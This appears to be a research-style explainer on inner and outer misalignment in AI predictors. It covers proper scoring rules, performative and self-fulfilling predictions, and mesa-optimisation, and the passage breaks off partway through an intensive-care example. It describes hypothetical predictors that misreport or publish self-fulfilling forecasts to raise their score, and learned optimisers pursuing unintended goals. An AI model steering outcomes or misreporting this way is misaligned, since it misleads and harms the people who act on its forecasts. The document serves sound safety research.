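# Inner and outer misalignment as causes of unintended optimisation in AI predictors

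## Predictors, training losses, and inner and outer misalignment

A predictor is an AI system that developers train to forecast observations, usually by giving each possible outcome a probability. Two separate faults can lead a predictor to steer the world towards particular outcomes, even though its task is only to describe. Outer misalignment is a fault in the training objective, the loss or score by which training selects one version of the system over another. For example, the objective may reward forecasts that make themselves come true. Inner misalignment occurs when training produces a system that pursues some goal other than the training objective. The two faults can look identical from the outside, but fixing one may do nothing to fix the other.

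### From a bank-run forecaster to a language model

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper with an AI that forecasts whether a particular bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money.

Leaving aside the people who read its forecasts, the forecaster is a function that takes in facts about the bank and outputs a probability of a run, such as 0.3. The output also depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. Developers collect an archive of past cases in which they know both the state of the bank beforehand and whether a run followed. They feed the model the state of the bank, compare its output with what happened, and compute a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to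 the actual outcome. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many times across the archive. If thin reserves preceded runs in the archive, parameter settings that respond to thin reserves have a lower loss, so training moves towards them without anyone writing a rule that thin reserves are a bad sign.

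Statisticians have long done this under the name of maximum likelihood estimation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that this method chooses the parameters that minimise the average logarithmic loss on a sample. If there is enough data and the family of models contains the true one, the method should settle on the true probabilities.

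A language model is the same kind of system with far more possible outcomes. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and its loss at each step depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the training text to footage from a camera. The camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead to writing on the internet, which is then scraped and filtered into training data. Predicting the text well requires some model of the world that produced it, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

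That leaves open what such a model is internally. The same authors list several possibilities, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent minimising its own loss and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. A developer cannot tell from a low training loss which of these training has produced. The authors' hopes depend on a myopic predictor, which makes each prediction as accurate as possible and does not sacrifice accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

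### Proper scoring rules

Developers have to choose the loss carefully, because some losses reward exaggeration. Suppose an analyst believes that a run has a 70% chance, and her pay equals the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Reporting 70% earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% earns her 0.70, so she maximises her expected pay by claiming to be certain when she is not.

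A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Write S(p, i) for the score of forecast p when outcome i occurs, and S(p, q) for the expected score when the outcomes have probabilities q. In the standard definition, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out, the rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. So a forecaster who believes q can never expect to gain by reporting something else, and under a strictly proper rule she expects to lose by it.

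The usual example is the log score, S(p, i) = ln pᵢ, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores zero, and any other forecast scores less. The arithmetic for the analyst who believes 70% is as follows.

| Reported chance of a run | Score if a run happens | Score if none happens | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
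| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

Reporting 90% improves her score a little in the seven cases out of ten when the run happens, but worsens it much more in the other three, when she had given only 10% to what occurred. Reporting less than 70% also worsens her score on average.

Strictly proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and I. J. Good discussed the logarithmic score in 1952. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the loss developers use to train language models, is the log score with its sign reversed. Anyone who trains a language model on text this way is therefore applying a strictly proper scoring rule.

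However, the guarantee requires q to stay fixed, because the inequality compares different reports p against the same q. Archived cases meet this condition, since nothing a model outputs today can change whether a bank failed in 1931. A forecast that the analyst keeps private also meets it, but one published on a front page does not, because readers act on it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover performative predictions, which are forecasts that change the probability of what they predict.

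### The oracle proposal

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that choose actions to reach a goal, because gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would help with almost any goal. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an alternative they called Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the safety case for such a system, which is that it affects the world only through its answers and that developers can build it without long-term goals. People would use its forecasts but still make the decisions themselves. The current form of the proposal is the "disinterested" Predictor described by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which has no stake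 in the outcomes its predictions bring about. They distinguish predicting agents, including liars and schemers, from being an agent, and they trace the danger to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Their training process therefore does not use the consequences of deployed predictions, a property they call consequence-invariance. Heitzig (2026) observes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that an output still becomes a cause of the events it describes as soon as somebody acts on it, so a predictor scored on what happens could, at least in principle, lower its loss by choosing among self-fulfilling answers.

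### When training produces an optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. They asked when a learned system will be an optimiser, including when it should not be one, and what its objective will be if it is.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because the definition concerns a system's internal mechanism, behaviour alone cannot establish that the system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimising for anything, because a person had already searched for a design that worked. An ordinary image classifier isn't an optimiser either, although gradient descent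 searched for its parameters during training.

A network could, however, run a search of its own, in which case there would be two optimisers, the training algorithm and the network it produced. The paper's term for the second is "mesa-optimiser", with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta"; a plainer term is "learned optimiser". Both terms refer to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The criterion a learned optimiser uses to choose among outputs is its learned objective, or mesa-objective. Developers write the training objective, but the learned objective is whatever criterion training found that produced good scores.

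Why would training find such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues put most weight on the variety of the task. A few fixed rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the strongest programs of the time looked ahead. The paper offers a toy model of the difference. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself costs training f(x) bits. Training must spread the remainder over all N situations, while the network can aim its whole x at the situation in front of it, so each situation receives

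(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training selects the x that makes this largest. Another bit of internal search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits of optimisation from training, so a more varied world favours a learned optimiser. The authors acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. It also assumes that training can find a network that performs search, but a process of small local improvements may not find one.

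The paper describes two other pressures towards search that apply directly to language models. First, training tends to favour compact solutions, and a search procedure is more compact than a long list of special cases. Second, people plan, so a network that must predict people needs some machinery for reasoning about planning, which it might reuse to make its own plans. However, a penalty on computing time favours stored heuristics over search.

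All this was theory in 2019, and the authors expected that demonstrating the effect in the systems of the day would require an artificial set-up. Researchers have since found something like it in small networks. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, only to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. Inside these networks they found a procedure resembling gradient descent, which fits a small model to the sequence so far and uses it to make the next prediction. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that training does lead to one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but that in general it does not lead to the plain version of that algorithm.

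*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of planning, in a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, with no planning algorithm built in. The network extends candidate paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes paths that run into obstacles. Wiping the carried-over contents of the 59 channels that store these paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

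There is less evidence of internal search in language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined the open Qwen-3 family for internal representations of a coming word that also shape the words before it. Given the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant", which push it to output "an" rather than "a". This ability grew with model size, but in rhyming couplets even the larger models they studied seldom planned far ahead. Representing one upcoming noun also falls short of searching among many candidates. Overall, training does sometimes produce internal search that nobody asked for, including in networks trained only to predict. These networks search for a route across a grid or a better fit to a sequence, and none of the experiments tested for a goal concerning the outside world.

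### Two gaps between intention and behaviour

The inner/outer distinction comes from the second question raised in 2019, about the learned optimiser's goal. Hubinger and colleagues called the gap between what the programmers intend and the training objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and the learned objective the inner alignment problem. Outer misalignment is a fault in the training objective, so a model can do well on it and still do what the developers did not want. With inner misalignment, the training objective may be fine, but the model pursues a different one. Researchers have since disputed where the boundary runs.

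The paper's example of inner misalignment is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a building with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent with the second goal will competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Its behaviour in the original mazes would not have revealed the problem. Evan Hubinger stressed in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that two models that behave the same way in training can pursue different goals, and that the difference comes from the training process's built-in tendency to favour some internal solutions over others.

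*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that prediction presents the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of, because the objective is so simple. This argument is about which goals training is likely to produce, so even if it is right, the objective itself could still be faulty.

### One bank run, two faults

Now suppose the newspaper's readers do see the forecast, and the bank is shaky but solvent. If the paper publishes a 30% chance of a run, most depositors stay calm and a run follows 30% of the time. If it publishes 95%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and a run follows 95% of the time. Either forecast is accurate once published. If the forecaster publishes 95% and the bank fails, the forecast is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define roughly as "a prediction that brings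 about its own truth".

In one version of the story, the developers trained the forecaster on live outcomes. They ran many variants in the newspapers of different towns, gave each a log score based on what then happened, and kept the variants with the best record. For a bank like this one, publishing 30% has an expected score of −0.61, while publishing 95% has an expected score of −0.20, because a nearly certain event is easier to forecast well. Selection therefore favours variants that publish 95%. Such a variant doesn't need to perform any search or represent depositors; a tendency to round up for shaky banks would be enough. This is outer misalignment, because the variant does what the score rewards, but the score rewards causing runs, and the developers wanted warnings of runs that were coming anyway.

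In the other version, the misalignment is inner. The developers trained the forecaster only on an archive of old cases, whose outcomes its forecasts could not affect, so training never rewarded influence and the best available score came from giving the right probabilities. But training happened to produce a learned optimiser, which searches for the forecast that events will match most closely. On the archive, that goal was hard to distinguish from plain accuracy, because the events were fixed and only the forecast could change. Once the newspaper publishes the forecasts, they can change events too, and the same search arrives at 95%. A different network with the same record on the archive, but without that goal, might have published 30%.

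Readers of the two newspapers would see the same figure and the same queue outside the bank. If the developers stopped scoring on live outcomes and retrained on the archive, they would remove the first forecaster's incentive to cause runs, but the second forecaster came from that kind of training.

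## What an accuracy score rewards when predictions change outcomes

In the bank-run story, the chance of a run depended on the number the newspaper printed. We can describe this dependence with a response function f, where f(p) gives the probabilities of the outcomes after a forecast p is published. The function is flat if nobody reads the forecast, since the chance of a run is then, say, 70% whatever the forecaster writes down, and it slopes if readers react.

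A forecast p is a fixed point when f(p) = p, meaning that it is accurate after it has had its effect. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because, if p and f(p) can be far apart, someone who reads "95%" learns little about the actual chance. They assume that the forecaster knows f but the score's designer does not.

### When an accurate public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with authority would prompt activity that changed the outcome. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the formal reply to two papers from 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on the outcome, from public ones, and asked when a public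 prediction of prices could still come true. Herbert Simon (1954) studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the likely winner or to the underdog. Both papers concluded that an accurate public forecast exists as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose there are two outcomes and f(p) − p is continuous. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the actual chance is at least 0%, so f(p) − p is zero or positive. If the forecaster publishes 100%, the actual chance is at most 100%, so f(p) − p is zero or negative. Therefore f(p) − p must be zero for at least one forecast from 0% to 100%, and that forecast is accurate. For more than two outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

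If outcomes don't respond continuously to the forecast, there may be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised Covid example. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Few infections follow a forecast above 50%, and many follow any other forecast, so no forecast is accurate. A forecaster minimising squared error would publish exactly 50%, and an outbreak would be certain to follow.

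Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that an accurate forecast might exist without anybody ever discovering it, because the forecaster has to know f to find the fixed point, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued the 1954 work with a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

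There can also be several fixed points, depending on how strongly people react to the forecast. This strength can be measured with a Lipschitz constant. The function f has Lipschitz constant L if moving the forecast by some distance never moves the outcome probabilities by more than L times that distance. If L is below 1, f has at most one fixed point, because applying f brings any two different points closer together, while two fixed points would stay the same distance apart.

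The response function that Oesterheld and colleagues chose for their bank is steeper than that in places:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The function from the printed figure to the true figure has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, and its slope is about 1.2 around 60%. The newspaper could print any of the three and be right.

### Why honesty stops paying

Proper scoring rules guarantee that no report has a higher expected score than the truth, q, when q doesn't depend on the report. Here q = f(p), so it changes with the report p. The performatively optimal prediction is the p that maximises the expected score S(p, f(p)), which takes this change into account.

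The quadratic score, which is Brier's rule up to rescaling, makes the algebra easy. With two outcomes, a forecaster who reports p when the true chance is q expects

S(p, q) = 1 − 2q + 4pq − 2p².

If q is fixed, the best report is p = q, and this honest report scores 1 − 2q + 2q². The score is 0.5 when the event is a coin toss and 1 when it is certain to happen or certain not to. An honest forecaster therefore scores higher in a more predictable world, which is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot affect how predictable the world is.

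Suppose, as an extreme case, that whatever chance the forecaster publishes becomes the true chance, so f(p) = p. Every forecast is then perfectly accurate, but a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 while a forecast of 100% scores 1. The score now measures only how predictable each forecast makes the event.

Real audiences are less obedient. A milder response function is a straight line,

f(p) = p* + a(p − p*),

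where p* is the fixed point and a is the strength of the forecast's influence. With a = 0.2, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the actual chance by two. Substituting f(p) for q and differentiating, with the effect through f included, gives

d/dp S(p, f(p)) = 4(f(p) − p) + a(4p − 2).

The term 4(f(p) − p) is the ordinary incentive to be accurate. The term a(4p − 2) is what the forecaster gains by pushing the event's probability away from 50%. At the fixed point p*, the first term is zero but the second is not, unless a = 0 or p* is exactly 50%. The score therefore still rises as the forecast moves in one direction from the honest forecast, p*. A small misreport in that direction lowers the score through lost accuracy in proportion to its square, but raises it through extra predictability in proportion to the misreport itself, so a small enough misreport increases the score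 overall.

For a below 0.5, setting the derivative to zero gives the best report,

p = p* + a(p* − ½) / (1 − 2a),

or 0% or 100% if the formula goes past either end. Take p* = 0.7. The honest report always earns 0.58, and the best report does as follows.

| Influence a | Best report | True chance after publication | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.585 |
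| 0.375 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.940 | 0.880 |

At a = 0.2, the forecaster overstates the chance by about five points to raise it by just over one. At a = 0.375, the best report reaches 100%. At a = 0.5, the squared terms cancel and the score rises in a straight line as the report increases to 100%, although the event then happens only 85% of the time. With stronger influence, the best report is still 100% but the event's actual probability moves closer to it, so the forecast is less inaccurate at a = 0.8 than at a = 0.5. The gap between the event's actual probability and the probability an honest forecast would have led to grows steadily as a increases.

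The log score limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. For p* = 0.7 and a = 0.2, the same calculation gives a best report of about 0.752, which makes the true chance 0.710. At a = 0.5, the best report is about 0.899 and the true chance becomes 0.799. The log score never rewards claiming certainty about an event that might still not happen, because the penalty for a 100% prediction that turns out wrong is infinite.

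The best report can understate the risk instead of exaggerating it when people work against the forecast, as drivers do when they avoid a road with a predicted jam. In that case, a is negative. With p* = 0.7 and a = −0.4, the best report is 0.656, which draws more drivers onto the road and raises the chance of a jam to 0.718. As before, the distortion improves the forecaster's score because a jam that is already more likely than not is easier to forecast when it becomes even more likely.

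An inaccurate forecast can score higher than every accurate one, even when there are several accurate forecasts to choose from. The bank example has three fixed points, where the forecast matches the chance of a run that it produces. Under the quadratic score, the fixed points at 10% and 90% each score 0.82 on average, and the one at 60% scores 0.52. A forecast of 100% scores 0.89, although a run then follows only 94.6% of the time.

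### How general the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues showed, for the most part, that a better proper score does not fix this problem and that the problem is not limited to unusual response functions.

They proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, there is a response function with that point as its only fixed point and some other report that scores higher. The response function they construct has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome probabilities. The proof starts from the case where f(p) = p. Every report is then accurate, but some earn higher scores than others, and some report p′ beats the chosen point p*. The proof then changes the response function so that it pulls the outcome probabilities slightly towards p*, which leaves p* as the only accurate forecast.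 The expected score of p′ changes smoothly with the strength of this pull, so if the pull is weak enough, p′ still scores higher than p*.

That result shows only that bad cases exist, but their next theorem covers typical ones. Suppose the response function f is drawn at random from a smooth family in which no single value or slope has positive probability. A Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing random smooth curves, is one example. Then with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both accurate and optimal. For a forecast to be both, the gain from influencing the outcome would have to be zero exactly at the fixed point. With two outcomes, this requires either that f is flat there or that both outcomes would earn the same score there, which for the quadratic score happens only at 50%. A random smooth curve almost never meets either condition.

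The theorem does not cover two kinds of forecast. The first is a forecast that nobody acts on, for which f is flat everywhere and honesty remains optimal, as in the classical theory. The second is a forecast that gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. If announcing that a run is certain makes it certain, the announcement is accurate and earns the highest possible score. Accurate forecasts can still do harm, and no bound on inaccuracy addresses that problem.

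The theorems describe which report scores best, and they are hard to dispute on that point. A predictor will publish that report only if its training has made it sensitive to f, and the theorems don't address whether training does this.

### How large the error can get

At a = 0.2 the forecaster in the table gained only 0.005 by misreporting, which raises the question of how much damage the incentive does in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues bounded the inaccuracy of an optimal report:

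‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ · ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

The double bars on the left denote the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. Df(p) is the slope of the response function, so its size measures how much the forecast changes the outcome probabilities. An honest forecaster's expected score varies with the true probabilities, and g(p) is the slope of that curve at p. It measures how much the expected score would rise if the world were slightly more predictable. γ measures how sharply the same curve bends at p, which determines how much a misreport lowers the expected score. So the error is small if the forecast has little influence, if greater predictability would raise the score only a little, or if misreporting would lower it a lot.

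For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the bound becomes |p − f(p)| ≤ a|p − ½|, which is never more than half of a. The forecaster with p* = 0.7 meets this bound exactly until the best report reaches 100%. For the log score, the gap is at most about 0.22 times a. These bounds are meaningful when influence is weak. For example, if each twenty-point change in the forecast moves the event's chance by one point, the best report under the quadratic score is within two and a half points of the event's resulting chance.

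The distance from the optimal report to the fixed point is harder to bound. When L is below 1, the distance is at most the inaccuracy divided by 1 − L, but this bound grows without limit as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues showed that no useful bound exists in that limit. In one of their examples, the actual chance of the event rises with the published forecast at a slope of 0.97 until the forecast reaches 80%, then levels off, so 80% is the only accurate forecast. A forecaster who publishes 0% brings the actual chance down to 2.4%. Under the quadratic score, this forecast scores 0.95, while publishing 80% scores 0.68. Anybody who checked the 0% forecast against events would find it off by only 2.4 points, and could not tell from that record that the event would have been likely under the accurate forecast.

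With more outcomes there are more ways to misreport, so they also ran a simulation with five. Each response function was a random table that listed, for each outcome, the probabilities that would result if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. A less certain forecast produced the corresponding mixture of those probabilities. They generated 1,000 tables and searched for the report that maximised the quadratic score for each. The search didn't finish within two minutes in 52 cases, which left 948 usable runs.

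The mean inaccuracy was 0.100, roughly the result of shifting seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The mean distance from the optimal report to the fixed point was 0.152, or about eleven points. Both distributions had long tails. The median inaccuracy was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs exceeded 0.138. The bound based on the strength of influence alone was very loose here, on average 0.40 above the actual error. The error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the fixed point was (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31). This fits the two-outcome formula, in which a predictor gains nothing from a small push away from a fixed point at 50%.

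These averages are for response functions drawn at random, and nobody has shown that the responses of newspaper readers or stock traders resemble such functions. The simulation also computed the optimal reports directly and did not train a predictor. It does show that substantial errors don't require a specially designed response function.

When there are exactly two possible outcomes, designers can build a proper score that makes the error as small as they like, though this has a drawback. No proper score can do this for three or more outcomes. In that case, when the prediction has only a weak influence on the outcome, the smallest error that any proper score can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

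### Stable models and optimal models

Machine-learning researchers had separately come across the same split. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) considers a model with parameters θ whose use changes the data it is later applied to. For example, when a bank's model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper defines the model's performative risk as its average loss on D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying it.

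Their paper defines two kinds of model one might look for. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. With a strictly proper score and a single forecast, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the score the model assigns. If μ is the coin's bias without the model's influence and ε is the strength of that influence, the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). This is the straight-line example in other notation. Setting μ = 0.16 and ε = 0.2 and adding the coin's baseline of one half gives a stable forecast of 0.7 and an optimal one of 0.767.

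Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the change in performative risk into "learning", which means fitting the world as it currently is, and "steering", which means moving the world to where the loss is lower. When the forecaster goes from 0.7 to 0.767, learning gets worse, because the new report would score 0.571 instead of 0.580 if the chance stayed at 70%. Steering adds 0.014, which brings the total to 0.585. The overall score doesn't show that the fit got worse and that the improvement came from steering.

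Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and neither the loss nor the data respond too abruptly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stressed that stable models can still be far from optimal, and worked on minimising performative risk directly. A standard way to bring stable and optimal models closer together is to add a penalty that makes the loss more curved. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this for forecasting, because the penalised score would no longer be proper and would reward misreporting even when the forecast had no influence.

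The two literatures also disagree about which kind of model is preferable. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider the optimum typically more desirable because it has the lowest risk. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability. Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of the loss is specified. If a lender's loss is measured in money, lower performative risk means more money, and steering outcomes is part of the model's purpose. A forecaster's score, however, is only a means of getting honest reports, so it fails when a less honest report scores better. Somebody who trains a predictor to minimise performative risk on a forecasting score has therefore specified the wrong objective, which is a clear case of outer misalignment.

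The optimum is also harder to recognise. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one can check whether a model is stable by looking at the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other model on the data each would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model even if a much better one exists. A newspaper that prints 90% and sees runs 90% of the time has no evidence in its records that 10% was available.

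### Later results

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate forecasts are, in one sense, easier to obtain if the forecaster can randomise, because the continuity condition of 1954 is then unnecessary. In the Covid example, a forecaster who tosses a coin between 49% and 51% will see an outbreak half the time, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proved that, for any response function with bounded outcomes, randomised forecasts can pass a whole collection of such statistical checks at once, and that efficient algorithms can find these forecasts for many useful collections. But the match holds only on average, since an outbreak is certain whenever the forecaster publishes 49%.

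The same paper shows that a predictor can pass every calibration check and still have the worst performative risk of any predictor in the comparison. In the obedient world, for example, a forecaster who always publishes 50% is perfectly calibrated but earns the lowest score that any accurate forecast can earn. So neither accuracy after publication nor the score identifies a good forecast.

Boeken and colleagues extended the negative results to conditional forecasts, such as the chance of many infections with and without social distancing. They proved that the classical proper scores generally fail to elicit correct forecasts, even when the forecast cannot affect the outcome under either policy. This is because the forecast can still influence which policy the government adopts, and one policy may lead to more predictable outcomes than the other.

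Stable models can be hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model when the influence, suitably scaled, is below 1. For a plain quadratic loss, the scaled influence is the Lipschitz constant, so this is the same threshold that guarantees a unique fixed point. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that just above 1, finding a stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for quadratic losses and straight-line responses. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With a single probability, like the bank's, one could try every percentage from 0 to 100.

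*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm will converge to stability if its average regret (its shortfall against the best fixed model in hindsight) goes to zero. This is compatible with the hardness result for single models because the paper counts a random mixture of models as stable. Both papers are about reaching fixed points, so neither removes the incentive to leave them when the score counts the forecast's own effect.

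Even an excellent accuracy score from a small test before release may be poor evidence of a predictor's accuracy elsewhere if its predictions strongly affect the people in the test. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well performance on a sample carries over to a population when either may react to the predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the test overstates the model's accuracy. The paper illustrates its bounds with German employment records, using predicted risk of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training. As the predictions sent more people to training, the guarantee on how well the model's performance would carry over became weaker.

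## When the best-scoring prediction does harm

A forecaster that exaggerates to improve its score is inaccurate, but it doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. If a newspaper overstates the chance that a concert will sell out and a few more readers buy tickets, little is lost. The bank run does hurt people, because four conditions hold: depositors act on the forecast, more than one forecast would come true if the newspaper printed it, the score is higher for the more certain of the possible outcomes, and that outcome, the run, is worse for people.

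### The four conditions

According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024), a prediction is self-fulfilling only if people find it credible enough to use, they use it, the situation is sensitive to how they use it, and the predicted outcome then occurs. A rain forecast fails the third condition, because carrying umbrellas doesn't affect whether it rains.

Several self-consistent forecasts matter because they give a predictor very different futures to choose between. When influence is weak, there is only one accurate forecast, and the predictor can usually gain only by nudging events slightly away from it. Even without several accurate forecasts, harm can occur if one available forecast leads to a worse outcome than another, as the intensive-care case below illustrates.

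Proper scores create a preference for certainty because an honest forecaster expects to score better in a more predictable world. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that an accurate forecast lying between other accurate forecasts never scores highest. With two outcomes, the best-scoring accurate forecast is therefore always the one with the lowest or highest probability. This also holds for the special two-outcome scores that keep the best report close to an accurate one, so improving accuracy this way doesn't remove the preference.

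As for the last condition, an ordinary score doesn't depend on whether outcomes are good or bad for people. Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that designers want this because a score that depended on which outcomes are good would require them to write down people's preferences over all outcomes, one of the hard problems that prediction-only systems were supposed to avoid.

### The bank run in numbers

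The bank's response function was f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were accurate. Under the quadratic score, the main candidates compare as follows.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

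The two accurate forecasts, 10% and 90%, score the same, so a predictor choosing between them by score has no reason to prefer a calm week to a probable run. If it can also make inaccurate forecasts, predicting a certain run scores 0.892, while the best forecast on the calm side, about 3%, scores only 0.844. The difference arises because a forecast of 100% comes true slightly more often than a forecast of 0%. A run still happens 8.1% of the time after a forecast of 0%, but the bank avoids one only 5.4% of the time after a forecast of 100%.

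That difference depends on a detail of the formula unrelated to depositors' welfare. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the figures would be mirror images and the best report would be 0%. The result also holds under the log score, where the best report for the original bank is about 97% and a run follows about 94% of the time.

A newspaper could also cause runs without looking for the best score. Suppose it prints the frequency of runs that followed its previous forecast for banks like this one. If it starts at 50%, runs follow 47.6% of the time, so it prints 47.6% next, and the figure falls towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, runs follow 71.8% of the time, and the figure rises towards 90%. Depositors may then suffer as much as they would if the newspaper sought the best score, but whether they do depends on the starting forecast. A predictor that searches over the effects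 of its own forecasts prints 100% wherever it starts, even if the bank's history is calm.

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe the same contrast in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), using two forecasts that would each be accurate if published, one giving outcome A an 80% chance and the other 30%. A system that maximises its expected score will publish 80%, whatever A is. A system that just reports its estimates could publish either, so something else must determine which one it publishes.

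### An intensive-care threshold

In Hudson's intensive-care example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 70% or lower therefore leads to a death rate of 90%, and a higher one leads to a death rate of 20%. No forecast is accurate, as in the Covid example from Boeken and colleagues.

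The quadratic score still ranks the inaccurate forecasts. For forecasts up to 70%, the true risk is 90%, so the expected score is

S(p, 0.9) = −0.8 + 3.6p − 2p².

This rises all the way to the threshold, where it reaches 0.74. For forecasts above 70%, the true risk is 20%, and the expected score is

S(p, 0.2) = 0.6 + 0.8p − 2p².

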